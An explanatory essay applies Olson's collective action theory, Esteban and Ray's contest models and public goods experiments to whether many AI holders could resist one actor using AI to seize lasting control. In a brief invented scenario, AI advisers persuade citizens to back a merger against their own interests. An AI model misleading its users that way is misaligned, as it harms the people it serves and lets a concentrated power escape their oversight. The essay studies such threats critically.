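# Group size, selective incentives and concentrated interests in resisting an AI hegemon

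## Why might many AI holders fail to stop one would-be hegemon?

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would be better off if they all acted, but each sees acting as against its own interest. Villagers who need a flood wall can face this problem, and so can countries that want a stable climate. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) was the first book-length study of one form of it, the free rider problem, in which people hold back because they expect to benefit even if they don't contribute.

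Several writers hope that if many people, firms and governments have their own powerful AI, no single actor will be able to use AI to dominate the others. Olson's theory gives a reason to doubt this, because the many AI holders might all want to prevent domination and still do little to stop it.

An *AI holder* is a person, firm or state that can direct capable AI systems for its own ends. A *would-be hegemon* is one actor, or a small united group, trying to use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for such control. AI must enable the actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A firm that only sells the best AI on the market is far from meeting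 these conditions.

### The counterweight argument

The case for spreading AI widely draws on an old political idea. In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and concludes that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly writes in *Our principles* (2026) that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way". He promises to put general AI in as many hands as possible. *Building Political Superintelligence* raises the larger hope that AI could make every person a far more capable citizen.

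*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the most definite version of the argument (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). In its proposal, everyone first gets a personal assistant that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers then improve AI by a step so small that the new generation could not defeat all the previous generation's systems combined, give everyone the improved version, and repeat the process. A developer who kept the newest model back would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which that developer would lose. The writer gives this gradual approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around a developer who refuses to share, and would much prefer a pause in AI development.

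Whether many AI holders can stop one hoarder depends heavily on how many of them combine their strength. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that strength adds up, that a million holders have one unit each, and that the hoarded model is worth 100,000 units. If every holder joins in, they outmatch the hoarder ten to one. If only one in a hundred joins in, they have 10,000 units between them, and the hoarder outmatches them ten to one. AI is equally widespread in both cases, and the outcome differs only because fewer holders took part.

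The argument can also fail because wide access to AI doesn't guarantee wide control of it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's alternative to concentrated power is access for end users, with no mention of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still call the result decentralised. A subscriber whose provider can slant the service or cut it off holds AI only as long as the provider allows it. Hardware trends also work against wide control. Computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and cheaper, but *All Watched Over* concedes that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

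The free-rider objection applies even if these difficulties go away and capable AI is both widely held and obedient. Obedient here means that the AI does what its holder directs and does not secretly serve anyone else.

### A shared interest and a private cost

In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours career profile first published in April 2025 and updated that December, Rose Hadshar gives as one reason for optimism that prevention is "in almost everyone's interests", including those of most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. This is plausible, since a billionaire, a mid-sized country and the second-best AI company all have a good deal to lose if somebody else ends up in charge of everything.

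An interest in an outcome gives AI holders a reason to want it, but they can want it without sacrificing anything. *Resistance* means any act that requires some sacrifice and lowers the would-be hegemon's chance of success, such as funding opposition, refusing business, sharing warnings, striking or protesting. Successful resistance produces a *collective good*, which benefits every member of a group whether or not they helped to provide it. *Free riding* is enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it.

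Street lighting is a familiar example. Suppose 100 households live on a dark lane, full lighting costs £5,000 a year, and each household values it at £80. Together they value it at £8,000, so it is worth having, and if each pays £50, each gains £30. But a household deciding alone sees that its £50 buys only a hundredth of the lighting, which is worth 80p to it, so it does better to keep the money whatever the others do. If all 100 households reason this way, none pays and the lane stays dark.

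*The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three features that produce the problem. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than it gets back from that contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. An AI holder can reason as the household did. If enough others resist, the would-be hegemon fails and the holder keeps its freedom without contributing. If too few resist, the holder's own contribution would not have saved it. Either way, it does better by staying out. The would-be hegemon has quite different incentives, because it bears the burden of its own bid and keeps what it wins.

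This argument describes people's incentives and doesn't predict what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that real people are not exclusively self-interested. Many would be ashamed to let their neighbours pay for the lamps. Others would refuse to pay even when they would gain by paying, because they hate being the sucker who pays for everyone else.

### What a holder could contribute

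Resistance can take many forms, and they differ in what they cost and in who gains.

| Contribution | Cost to the holder | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Money for opposition groups or watchdogs | The money | Everyone under threat; the recipients also gain income |
| Computing power, for instance to audit a suspect AI system | Work that the holder's own AI cannot do meanwhile | Everyone who depends on the system |
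| Refusing to buy from, sell to or work for the would-be hegemon | A worse supplier, a lost sale or a lost wage | Everyone under threat, and the would-be hegemon's competitors most of all |
| Warnings | Time, and perhaps a secret or a business relationship | Whoever hears in time, and whoever they then protect |
| Legal or political work | Fees, staff and often years of effort | Everyone whom the ruling or law covers |
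| Personal risk, as in whistleblowing or protest | A job, liberty or safety | Everyone under threat; the person at risk gains no more than the rest |

A rival company that urges customers to leave the would-be hegemon may win those customers, so it has a private reason to do something useful to everyone. A whistleblower is in a much worse position, because one person takes all the risk while millions benefit. Hadshar's remedies include stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, which would reduce that risk.

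Some contributions have almost no effect unless many people make them together. One novelist who keeps her books out of a training set, for example, will not trouble an AI company. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes bodies that represent large pools of data, because a pool has bargaining power that its individual members lack. That may well be true, but somebody has to assemble the pool, and a novelist outside it could still benefit from any limits it won on AI companies.

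Several of these contributions may also become less effective over time. Stead and Hobbs write that ordinary people have historically been able to withhold labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government from those in power. Automation could weaken each of these. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that strikes will cease to be possible once people have no jobs, and that human weapons would make no difference against a fully automated military. A holder that waits to see whether others will act first may therefore have little left to offer when it decides to help.

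### Having an interest, knowing it and acting on it

In the same interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar why the vast majority wouldn't win if almost nobody wants extreme power concentration. Hadshar gave two main reasons. Change might come too fast for existing institutions to respond. People might also not understand what was going on, because events were confusing, because the powerful had better AI for making sense of them, or because someone was deliberately obscuring the facts. The 80,000 Hours profile calls this second danger "epistemic interference" and warns that it could erode people's ability to coordinate in their own interests.

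Both reasons concern people who would act if they had the time or understood the threat. The free-rider objection is that even people who have the time and understand the threat may leave others to act.

An invented scenario in the profile helps separate the two. By 2032 a council of officials and executives oversees American AI. The president proposes to block a merger between two companies, Apex AI and Paradox AI, which together would control 60% of the computing power for training and running AI in the United States. Most people would lose from the merger, but when they ask their AI advisers, usually older Apex or Paradox models, the advisers argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. These citizens don't realize that they have an interest in blocking the merger, and the president's proposal quietly fails.

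If the advisers were honest but nothing else changed, every citizen would learn that the merger is dangerous. Somebody would still have to pay for the lawsuit, give up a good Apex subscription or risk a career by leaking documents. Each citizen would rather it were someone else, so they would not act on their interest even though they knew it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In a pure coordination problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines it, people fail because they lack information, not because their interests conflict. Some seizures of power look like coordination problems. Hadshar cites Singh's argument that coups are coordination games, which plotters can win by preventing others from coordinating against them. In 1967, sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Hadshar recommends trustworthy AI advisers and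 public disclosure of what AI systems can do, and both would help with coordination failures. They would help much less when people already know that contributing isn't worth it to them, like the household whose £50 buys 80p of light.

American opinion surveys give a rough idea of how wide the gap between knowing about a problem and acting on it can be. Large majorities told CBS News that AI companies encourage people to use AI to increase the companies' own power. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Answering a pollster requires no sacrifice, so these figures measure people's opinions but not what they would give up to act on them.

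Some people do act. Protesters have rallied against the construction of data centres in dozens of states, and New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, a later survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their own area, up 12 percentage points since the spring, while their broader views of AI had stayed stable. This counts against any version of the objection in which nobody acts. But someone who fights a local data centre may be protecting a water supply or a quiet street, so it is hard to infer what they would give up to stop a distant hegemon. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on that narrower cause. Free riding could explain the small number, but so could the newness of the subject.

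Giving each person better AI may not be enough to stop a would-be hegemon either, because people would still have to form a coalition to act as a counterweight. *Agentic AI* (2026), which analyzes whether AI agents will empower their users, leaves aside how those users might build viable coalitions.

Whether the free-rider objection defeats that argument depends on three claims, any of which could be false or only partly true.

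1. **Large groups organise worse than small ones.** David Hume made the observation in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but among a thousand each will look for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". Olson built a theory on it.
2. **Resisting a would-be hegemon is a case of this.** Perhaps it is not. The stakes are far higher than a dark lane, and some AI holders are states and giant firms whose contributions others would certainly notice.
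3. **AI changes the result.** Agents that find allies and negotiate for their owners at little cost might let a crowd act like a committee. AI might equally strengthen the other side, for example by replacing the human helpers whose refusal could once stop a coup.

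## Why would a small group organise more easily than a large one?

Before 1965, economists and political scientists commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would band together to pursue it, much as one person pursues a private interest. Olson's *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry that sums up his theory, finds this belief in Marxian accounts of class conflict and in J.K. Galbraith's "countervailing power", the idea that powerful sellers will eventually face equally powerful buyers. The hope that many AI holders will balance one would-be hegemon rests on a similar belief.

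In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that it is contradictory to expect a large group to act on its common interest because its members are rational and self-interested. A large group of such people will not do so "unless there is coercion or some other special device". He had trade unions, farm lobbies and cartels in mind. He did not discuss AI, so any conclusion about AI holders is an inference from his model.

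Olson began with a competitive market. Wheat farmers would all like a higher price, and if demand is steady enough they could all get one by growing less. But a farmer who cuts back alone gets the same price as everybody else and has less wheat to sell. So each farmer grows more, and the price falls. Olson saw that lobbying has the same structure. If the farmers want the government to prop up the price, somebody has to pay for organisers and advertising, and a farmer who pays gets the same price as a farmer who doesn't.

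### How much will one member pay for?

Olson's model starts with how much of a collective good one member would buy without any help. Let *T* be the amount of the good, *C* its cost and *V* its value to the whole group. Let *F* be the fraction of that value which goes to the member. The member's net gain is then *FV* − *C*. It keeps buying as long as a little more of the good adds more to *FV* than to *C*, and it stops where

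*F* × (d*V*/d*T*) = d*C*/d*T*

The left side is the member's share of the extra value, and the right side is the extra cost. The group would do best to keep adding to the good until the extra value to everyone equals the extra cost, d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Since *F* is less than one, the member stops before that point, and the group ends up with too little of the good.

The member may also buy none of the good, because it will pay alone only if its total gain exceeds the total cost. This means *FV* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C*/*V*. Start-up costs make this condition harder to meet, because a group may need a formal organisation before it gets any of the good.

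Suppose several companies have begun to distrust an AI supplier they depend on, and could pay for audits of its systems. Each audit is worth $120,000 to the companies as a group. The first costs $10,000 and each later one costs $20,000 more than the one before, because the easy checks come first. Putting together an audit team costs another $50,000. The group should buy six audits, which are worth $720,000 and cost $410,000 including the team. A seventh would cost $130,000, more than it is worth.

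If there are two equal customers, an audit is worth $60,000 to each. Either would pay for three audits alone, since three cost $140,000, including the team, and are worth $180,000 to the buyer. Neither would pay $70,000 for a fourth. Unless they reach an agreement, they get three audits when they should have six.

With three equal customers, an audit is worth $40,000 to each. One customer acting alone would pay $90,000 for two audits and get back $80,000, and buying any other number would also lose money. So nobody pays alone, although the audits are worth as much to the group as before.

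### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

The two customers are what Olson called a *privileged group*, in which at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. Such a group will probably get some of the good, though usually too little.

The three customers are an intermediate group, which Wikisum's summary *The logic of collective action* defines as one where no member will pay alone, but a member who holds back noticeably affects the supply of the good or what the others pay. If all three split the bill for six audits, each pays about $137,000 and gains $240,000 in benefit. If one refuses, the other two face $205,000 each for the same six audits. They will notice, and they can make their own payments depend on the third customer's. The three might reach a deal, or they might fail because each hopes the other two will go ahead without it.

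A thousand equal customers are a *latent group*, one so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others. Each customer's fair share of the bill is $410, and an audit is worth $120 to each. If one customer refuses to pay, each of the others pays 41 cents more. None of them will change its plans over 41 cents, so threatening to walk out achieves nothing and there is little to bargain about. Olson held that members of a latent group need an incentive to contribute besides the collective good, such as a reward that only contributors receive.

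In this example, the total value of the audits is the same for any number of customers, which makes sense if they divide a fixed benefit. If each new customer instead had its own stake in the audits, the total would grow with the group, and some critics of Olson argue that larger groups may then do better.

### Shares, sponsors and organising costs

Olson gave three separate reasons why larger groups find it harder to organise. The most direct is that each member of a larger group usually gets a smaller share of the benefit and so stops contributing sooner. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* quotes the conclusion from his book that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of the best supply of a collective good.

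A larger group is also less likely to contain anyone with enough at stake to provide the good alone. Without such a member, the group may get none of the good rather than too little of it, as happened when the two customers became three. But a large group with very unequal stakes may still contain such a member.

Finally, a larger group has a higher *organising cost*, the cost of finding the members, informing them and reaching an agreement. Three customers can settle things on one call, but with a thousand, someone has to bear the cost of tracking them down, explaining the plan and collecting the money before the group has bought a single audit.

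Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that tradesmen in a town could combine easily, while country people, "dispersed in distant places, cannot easily combine together". Olson suggests in his dictionary entry that this was partly because of poor roads and slow communications, and that farmers in rich countries are much less handicapped today. Better communication lowers the cost of organising, but it doesn't raise anyone's share of the gain. Even if the thousand customers could talk to one another for free, each would still have only $120 at stake in an audit that costs at least $10,000.

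As evidence, Olson cites large groups that mostly haven't organised. No major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and includes most of them. The unemployed have no organisation of their own anywhere, and most taxpayers and most poor people don't belong to one that works mainly for them. This fits his theory, but it is weak evidence about size in particular, because poor and unemployed people would have little money to give to a cause even in a small group.

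### A million holders and a single actor

Suppose a million equal AI holders could buy a defence against a would-be hegemon for $10 million, and the defence is worth $1 billion to them in total. If they all split the cost equally, each would pay $10 for a benefit worth $1,000.

If protection rises in proportion to spending, one holder's $10 buys a millionth of the defence. That millionth is worth $1,000 to the group, but the holder gets only a millionth of the $1,000, or a tenth of a cent, so a holder deciding alone keeps the $10.

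Under Olson's condition, a holder would buy the whole defence alone if their share of the total stake exceeded *C*/*V*, which here is $10 million divided by $1 billion, or 1%. A group of 99 equal holders is therefore privileged, while the group of a million is far from it.

A single actor with the whole $1 billion at stake would pay the $10 million and come out $990 million ahead. It would still pay if it had only $11 million at stake, about a ninetieth of the million holders' combined stake. A would-be hegemon is in this position when it decides whether to fund its own bid, if it really is one actor and keeps what it wins. The million holders could therefore have far more at stake in total than the hegemon and still be outspent.

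Much depends on the assumption that protection rises in proportion to spending. If the defence did nothing until the full $10 million had come in, a holder whose $10 completed the sum would be *pivotal*, and that $10 would bring it the full $1,000. A holder should pay if it thinks its chance of being pivotal is better than one in a hundred. In a group of a million the chance will usually be much smaller, but an all-or-nothing defence still gives a holder some reason to pay that a proportional one doesn't.

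The economist Vilfredo Pareto made a similar argument decades before Olson. In the passage that Esteban and Ray reprint, he imagines a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. The recipient "will expend a great deal of energy" on getting the measure through and will probably succeed, because the thousand will resist only weakly. Pareto was explaining why governments so often protect industries from foreign competition. The recipient has a *concentrated interest*, a large stake held by one person or a few, while the thousand have a *dispersed interest*, a small stake held by each of many people.

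Both sides in Pareto's example have the same total at stake, so the imbalance comes entirely from how the stakes are divided. But each loser has both very little to lose and very little influence, and either is a reason to do nothing. Someone might ignore a one-franc loss even if a single letter could certainly prevent it. In the defence example, each holder has $1,000 at stake, but contributing $10 still isn't worth it because it changes so little. A would-be AI hegemon threatens each person with a loss of much more than a franc, so only the lack of influence could explain why people who understood the threat would do nothing.

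### American sugar

US sugar policy is a standard real-world example of the pattern Pareto described. The government limits low-tariff imports and how much domestic processors may sell. It also lends processors money against their sugar, which they can hand over instead of repaying the loan. They therefore have little reason to sell for less than the loan rate, which works as a price floor. In 2022 refined beet sugar sold wholesale for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, while the world price of refined sugar was 24.2 cents.

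GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, contains estimates of who gains and who loses.

| | Total per year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to sugar producers | $1.4–2.7 billion | About $100,000–190,000 for each of roughly 14,000 farms |
| Loss to consumers | $1.0–3.4 billion | About $3–10 per person |
| Loss to all sugar users, including food manufacturers | $2.5–3.5 billion | |

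An average farm thus has at least 10,000 times as much at stake as an average consumer, even though sugar users lose more in total than producers gain. The exact figures are uncertain because the underlying studies date from 2000 to 2020 and the estimate per person rests on a model that GAO built in 2000. But any resulting errors could hardly close so wide a gap.

Congress made the support more generous in July 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised the loan rate from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound for raw cane sugar and from 25.38 to 32.77 cents for refined beet sugar. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) described this as the first meaningful increase in 40 years. The loan rate acts as a price floor, so raising it makes little difference while market prices are well above it. But Turner calculated in *OBBB Delivers Historic Increase to Sugar Loan Rates* that by late 2025 the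 price of refined beet sugar was only 16% above the new floor.

Sugar doesn't fit Olson's argument perfectly, because fourteen thousand farms is a large group and an average farm could leave the lobbying to the others. The industry's structure probably helps it organise anyway. The largest 1% of farms plant a quarter of the acreage, so if benefits follow acreage, each of these 140 or so farms gains $2.5–4.8 million a year. Thirteen processors received government sales allocations in 2022, and at least eleven of them were co-operatives or belonged to families or companies that also owned sugar farms. Many farmers therefore already have an organisation to work through.

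The losing side also includes firms with far more than $10 at stake. GAO estimated that food manufacturers could lose up to $1.8 billion a year if they can't pass the higher price on to their customers. Sweet makers have good reason to lobby against the programme, yet it has survived. So the contrast between a few winners and many losers can't be the only thing keeping it going.

### What does the argument assume?

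Olson wrote that his argument holds even when members agree unanimously about what they want and how to get it. The holder that keeps its $10 has calculated correctly, and the argument doesn't assume that anyone is stupid, ignorant or lazy.

Olson assumed that members mostly look after their own interests. In defence of this, he wrote that patriotism is probably the strongest non-economic loyalty of modern times, yet no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions. This doesn't prove that citizens are selfish. People who would gladly pay if everyone else did might also want compulsory taxes, because compulsion assures them that the others will pay.

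Some experiments also count against the assumption. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a collective good as well as small groups did, although each person's contribution made almost no difference. A hundred people is far fewer than a million AI holders, but Olson's theory predicts that even a group of that size would have trouble providing the good. Olson also thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups, and a movement against a would-be hegemon might be more like one of those than like a farm lobby.

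The model also treats contributing as a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate. A self-interested player who meets the others only once has no reason to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, each can cooperate on condition that the others do, so a player who stops may lose the others' help later.

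Olson considered a similar objection, that a rational member will keep paying because the others would stop if it stopped. He replied that in a large organisation the loss of one member's dues doesn't noticeably add to anyone else's burden, so it won't drive anyone else away. This reply requires each missing payment to have too little effect on the other members to change what they do, even if they can see who hasn't paid. A public register could list every holder that failed to pay its $10, but each missing payment would lower any other holder's protection by only a tenth of a cent, and a loss that small gives nobody a reason to stop paying in return.

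## Does a larger group always do worse?

Olson's claim about large groups covers both how much each member gives and how much the group gives in total, but a larger group can give more in total even if each member gives less. Ten people who give $10 each raise $100, while a thousand who give 50 cents each raise $500, so a would-be hegemon should worry more about the larger group.

Scholars generally agree, according to Esteban and Ray, that members tend to give less as a group grows, but they disagree about how much the group gives in total. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), use a power cut to show how the total can rise even when members give less on average. Somebody has to ring the electricity company, and everyone would rather somebody else did. A smaller proportion of people may ring when a cut affects a whole city than when it affects one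 street, but the company usually gets more calls from the city.

### Goods that cost the same however many people share them

John Chamberlin and others argued from 1974 onwards that Olson's conclusion depends on members dividing the good among themselves. If they all enjoy it in full, the total amount provided can rise as the group grows.

Suppose each member wants to give a little less when the total is higher, and a newcomer joins and gives something. The total then rises, even though the original members each give less. If it did not rise, each original member would want to give at least as much as before, and the newcomer's gift would push the total up, which is a contradiction. The argument fails if the newcomer also takes a share of the good, because the original members then have less to gain and may cut their gifts sharply.

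The companies that wanted audits of their AI supplier are a borderline case. Either of two customers acting alone would pay for three audits, but nobody would once a third customer had cut everyone's share of the benefit. Suppose instead that the third customer brings its own stake, so that an audit is still worth $60,000 to each. Any one of them would still pay for three audits, even if there were a thousand customers. The larger group does no worse in absolute terms, but it falls further short of what would be best for it, because three customers should buy nine audits and two should buy six. In this case, Olson was right that a larger group falls further short, but wrong that it is less likely to get anything at all.

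Oliver and Marwell use the term "jointness of supply" for goods that cost the same no matter how many people enjoy them. Shared computer terminals lack it. A department of a hundred people needs ten times as many terminals as a department of ten, so a member of the larger department who buys one terminal gets a tenth of the benefit. Olson's argument works well for goods like these. A bridge has jointness of supply, and so does most political lobbying, because a campaign for a new law costs its organisers the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million.

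When costs are fixed in this way, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who will pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres deciding whether to join BITNET, an early international network. They suppose that one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to pay the whole fee. A centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of having such a person. The chance rises to about 60% with a hundred users and is close to certain with a thousand.

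A larger group may need fewer contributors. To buy a $125 software package, a centre where everyone would give exactly $5 needs 25 contributors. If the amounts people would give vary moderately around $5, as few as 15 people could buy it in a centre of 100 users, and as few as 7 in a centre of 10,000, because the larger centre has more people who are unusually keen or rich. Those seven still have to find one another, but Oliver and Marwell think this is easier than it sounds because rich people tend to know other rich people and activists go to the same meetings.

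They support their view with a 1969 study by Scott and El-Assal, in which larger universities had more demonstrations and other such unrest, and size was the only significant predictor the researchers measured. This is good evidence that large groups can produce some collective action. It is weaker evidence about the typical member, since a demonstration needs only a minimum number of participants, and a larger university is more likely to have them.

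Oliver and Marwell also concede to Olson that if everyone's interest and resources are equally small, collective action will generally not happen, whatever the size of the group. The million equal AI holders, each with $1,000 at stake, are in this position.

Neither Chamberlin nor Oliver and Marwell discuss AI, but the distinction applies here too. A lawsuit that stops a would-be hegemon from taking over a rival costs the same however many people it protects, while the cost of securing every holder's computers against attack rises with each holder. A larger group size should therefore hinder the lawsuit less than the security work.

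### When two groups compete

Most of these arguments concern a single group that wants something, but a group resisting a would-be hegemon has an opponent whose efforts also affect the result. Esteban and Ray's model includes an opponent, and its results depend on how fast the cost of effort rises, which Olson had mostly left aside.

In their model several groups compete for a prize. A group has *N* members, each of whom puts in effort *a*, and its chance of winning, *p*, is its share of the total effort *A* put in by all groups. The prize can have a public part *P*, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part *M*, which the members divide equally. If λ is the weight on the public part, each member of the winning group receives

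*w* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*M*/*N*

A tariff that raises prices by 10% for every producer is public in this sense, and a fixed sum of money for the industry is private. Effort costs the member *v*(*a*), so the member's expected payoff is *pw* − *v*(*a*). Taking everyone else's effort as given, the member stops where a little more effort adds as much to the expected prize as it adds to the cost:

(1 − *p*)*w*/*A* = *v*′(*a*)

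Here *v*′(*a*) is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort. Olson in effect assumed that it is constant. Esteban and Ray let it rise, and measure the rise by its elasticity, the percentage increase in marginal cost when effort increases by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, marginal cost is the same for the hundredth hour as for the first. If it is one, doubling the effort doubles the marginal cost, as happens when total cost is proportional to the square of effort.

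Suppose groups of 10 and 20 people compete for a sum of money that the winners will share equally. Each member of the larger group has half as much to gain. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort (an elasticity of one), each also makes half as much effort, so the groups' totals are equal and neither is more likely to win. If marginal cost rises faster, effort per person falls by less than half and the larger group is more likely to win. If it rises more slowly, effort per person falls by more than half and the smaller group is more likely to win, as Olson would have predicted.

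Esteban and Ray's first theorem generalises this. When the elasticity is always above one, larger groups are more likely to win however the prize is split between public and private parts. When it is lower, larger groups are still more likely to win as long as the public part makes up enough of what each member receives. The fraction needed is at most one minus the elasticity, so with an elasticity of 0.5 it is enough for half of each member's benefit to be public. A second theorem gives the same condition for a single group that grows while its rivals adjust their efforts in response.

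Esteban and Ray have two reasons to expect marginal cost to rise. Each extra hour is harder to give, because there are only 24 in a day. Each extra sum of money is also harder to give if people can't borrow freely for a political campaign and have to cut back on things they value more and more. Both reasons apply most strongly to people who aren't rich. Esteban and Ray therefore expect to see large groups in battles over welfare or job training, where people give time, and small groups in battles over tariffs or tax cuts, where they give money. They add that conquerors have long preferred to divide their opponents, which would be a strange policy if small groups were more effective.

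However, a better chance of winning doesn't always make members better off. Esteban and Ray show that members of larger groups have higher expected payoffs if the prize is purely public, but always have lower ones if it is purely private, even when their group is more likely to win.

Size can also help when efforts don't simply add up. A thousand people in a square for an hour make a demonstration, which one person couldn't do by standing there for a thousand hours. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, add this to the model and mention the 2016 South Korean protests against President Park Geun-hye as an example. They find that if members' efforts are hard enough to substitute for one another, the larger group is more likely to win, even when marginal cost is constant and members must divide the whole prize. Marches and boycotts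 may well fit this description, but fundraising doesn't, since one cheque for $1,000 is worth as much as a thousand cheques for $1.

### A million holders against one actor

None of these papers discusses a would-be hegemon, but their model gives a rough idea of how much the cost of effort could matter. The figures below are calculations from the model and do not appear in the papers.

Let *N* holders have a stake of *w* each, and let them face one actor whose stake is *W* = *Nw*, as large as all of theirs combined. Effort *a* costs *a*^(1+*k*)/(1+*k*) on both sides, so marginal cost is *a*^*k* and its elasticity is *k*. Write *A* for the holders' total effort and *B* for the actor's. The holders' chance of winning is *A*/(*A* + *B*). Each holder stops where

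*w* × *B*/(*A* + *B*)² = (*A*/*N*)^*k*

and the single actor stops where

*Nw* × *A*/(*A* + *B*)² = *B*^*k*

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives

*A*/*B* = *N*^((*k*−1)/(*k*+1))

Cheikbossian and Fayat's general formula gives the same result for this case. With a million holders, the outcome changes from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory as *k* rises.

| *k* | What doubling one's effort does to marginal cost | Holders' total effort compared with the actor's | Holders' chance of winning |
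|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | One millionth | About one in a million |
| 0.5 | Raises it by 41% | One hundredth | About 1% |
| 1 | Doubles it | Equal | 50% |
| 2 | Quadruples it | A hundred times | About 99% |

The top row is easier to understand in dollars. Suppose each of the million holders has $1,000 at stake, the actor has $1 billion at stake, and a unit of effort costs $1. The actor then spends only about $1,000. Against that, a holder's first dollar would raise the chance of winning by about a thousandth, which is worth about $1 to that holder. Each holder, deciding separately, therefore has almost no reason to resist, and together they spend a tenth of a cent.

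When *k* is one, the actor bears a cost of $125 million and the holders bear $125 in total, yet each side has a 50% chance of winning. This is because each holder makes a tiny effort that costs almost nothing, while the actor has to make an enormous effort alone, at a steeply rising cost. Rising costs therefore help the holders only if the actor faces them too. That is a reasonable assumption if effort means a person's spare time, but a would-be hegemon is more likely to hire people and buy computing power, and its marginal cost may hardly rise at all. If the actor could buy any amount of effort at $1 a unit, while each holder still paid *a*²/2 dollars for an effort of *a*, the holders' chance would fall to about one in a thousand.

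The result also depends on how much each holder stands to lose. A stake of $1 million per holder may be a better estimate of what people would lose under permanent domination. If the actor's stake stays at $1 billion, the holders now win about 97% of the time when *k* is one. But at constant marginal cost they win only about one time in a thousand, although their combined stake is a thousand times the actor's. In that case, adding more holders doesn't change the odds, which depend only on how one holder's stake compares with the actor's.

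### The cost of taking part at all

In Esteban and Ray's model, the marginal cost of effort starts near zero, so everybody contributes something. Real people must first read the appeal, decide whether to believe it and find out where to send the money. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, add small fixed costs of this kind to a standard model of a collective good with rising marginal costs. They recover one of Olson's main results, that large groups fail to provide the good, if it is sufficiently rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves less for others.

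In the contest above, even a tiny cost of taking part keeps most holders out. When *k* is one and each holder has $1,000 at stake, taking part makes a holder better off by about an eightieth of a cent. If it costs one cent, only about 2,100 of the million holders take part, and their chance of winning drops from 50% to about 4%. If it costs ten cents, about 25 take part and their chance is 0.5%.

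The condition about rivalry matters here because one person's freedom doesn't use up anyone else's. The holders in this example fare as badly as people dividing a prize only because each has a millionth as much at stake as the actor. With $1 million each at stake, about 1,250 of them would take part even if joining cost $100, and they would win slightly more than half the time. So a fixed cost that would defeat a campaign over a small loss might not defeat one over a very large loss, provided the hegemon's marginal costs rise steeply. AI agents could change both the fixed and the marginal costs for either side.

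A larger group can do worse for another reason when a task needs a fixed number of people. Suppose a newspaper will publish an accusation against an AI company only if two employees confirm it. If the office has two employees, each knows that the story depends on them, but if it has two hundred, each can hope that two others will come forward. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, show that when a task needs a fixed number of contributors greater than one, and nobody gets their contribution back if the task fails, success becomes less likely as the group grows, even in the best equilibrium in which all members behave alike.

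In a model by Wang and Zudenkova (2014), members contribute repeatedly to a collective good but are occasionally unable to. Adding members strengthens cooperation while the group is fairly small and weakens it once the group is large.

### What people do in experiments

The models disagree about the effect of size because they make different assumptions, so we also need to look at how people behave. Experimenters mostly use the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players. A player's incentive to give depends on the return, which is the amount each player gets back when somebody puts in a dollar. If the return is 30 cents in a group of ten, a dollar in the pot is worth $3 to the group but costs the giver 70 cents, so a purely self-interested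 player gives nothing.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated group size from the return each member gets from contributions, since the two often change together. Larger groups did worse when that return fell as the group grew, but not when it stayed the same. The largest groups they tested had only ten members, so critics could object that the result may not hold for much larger groups.

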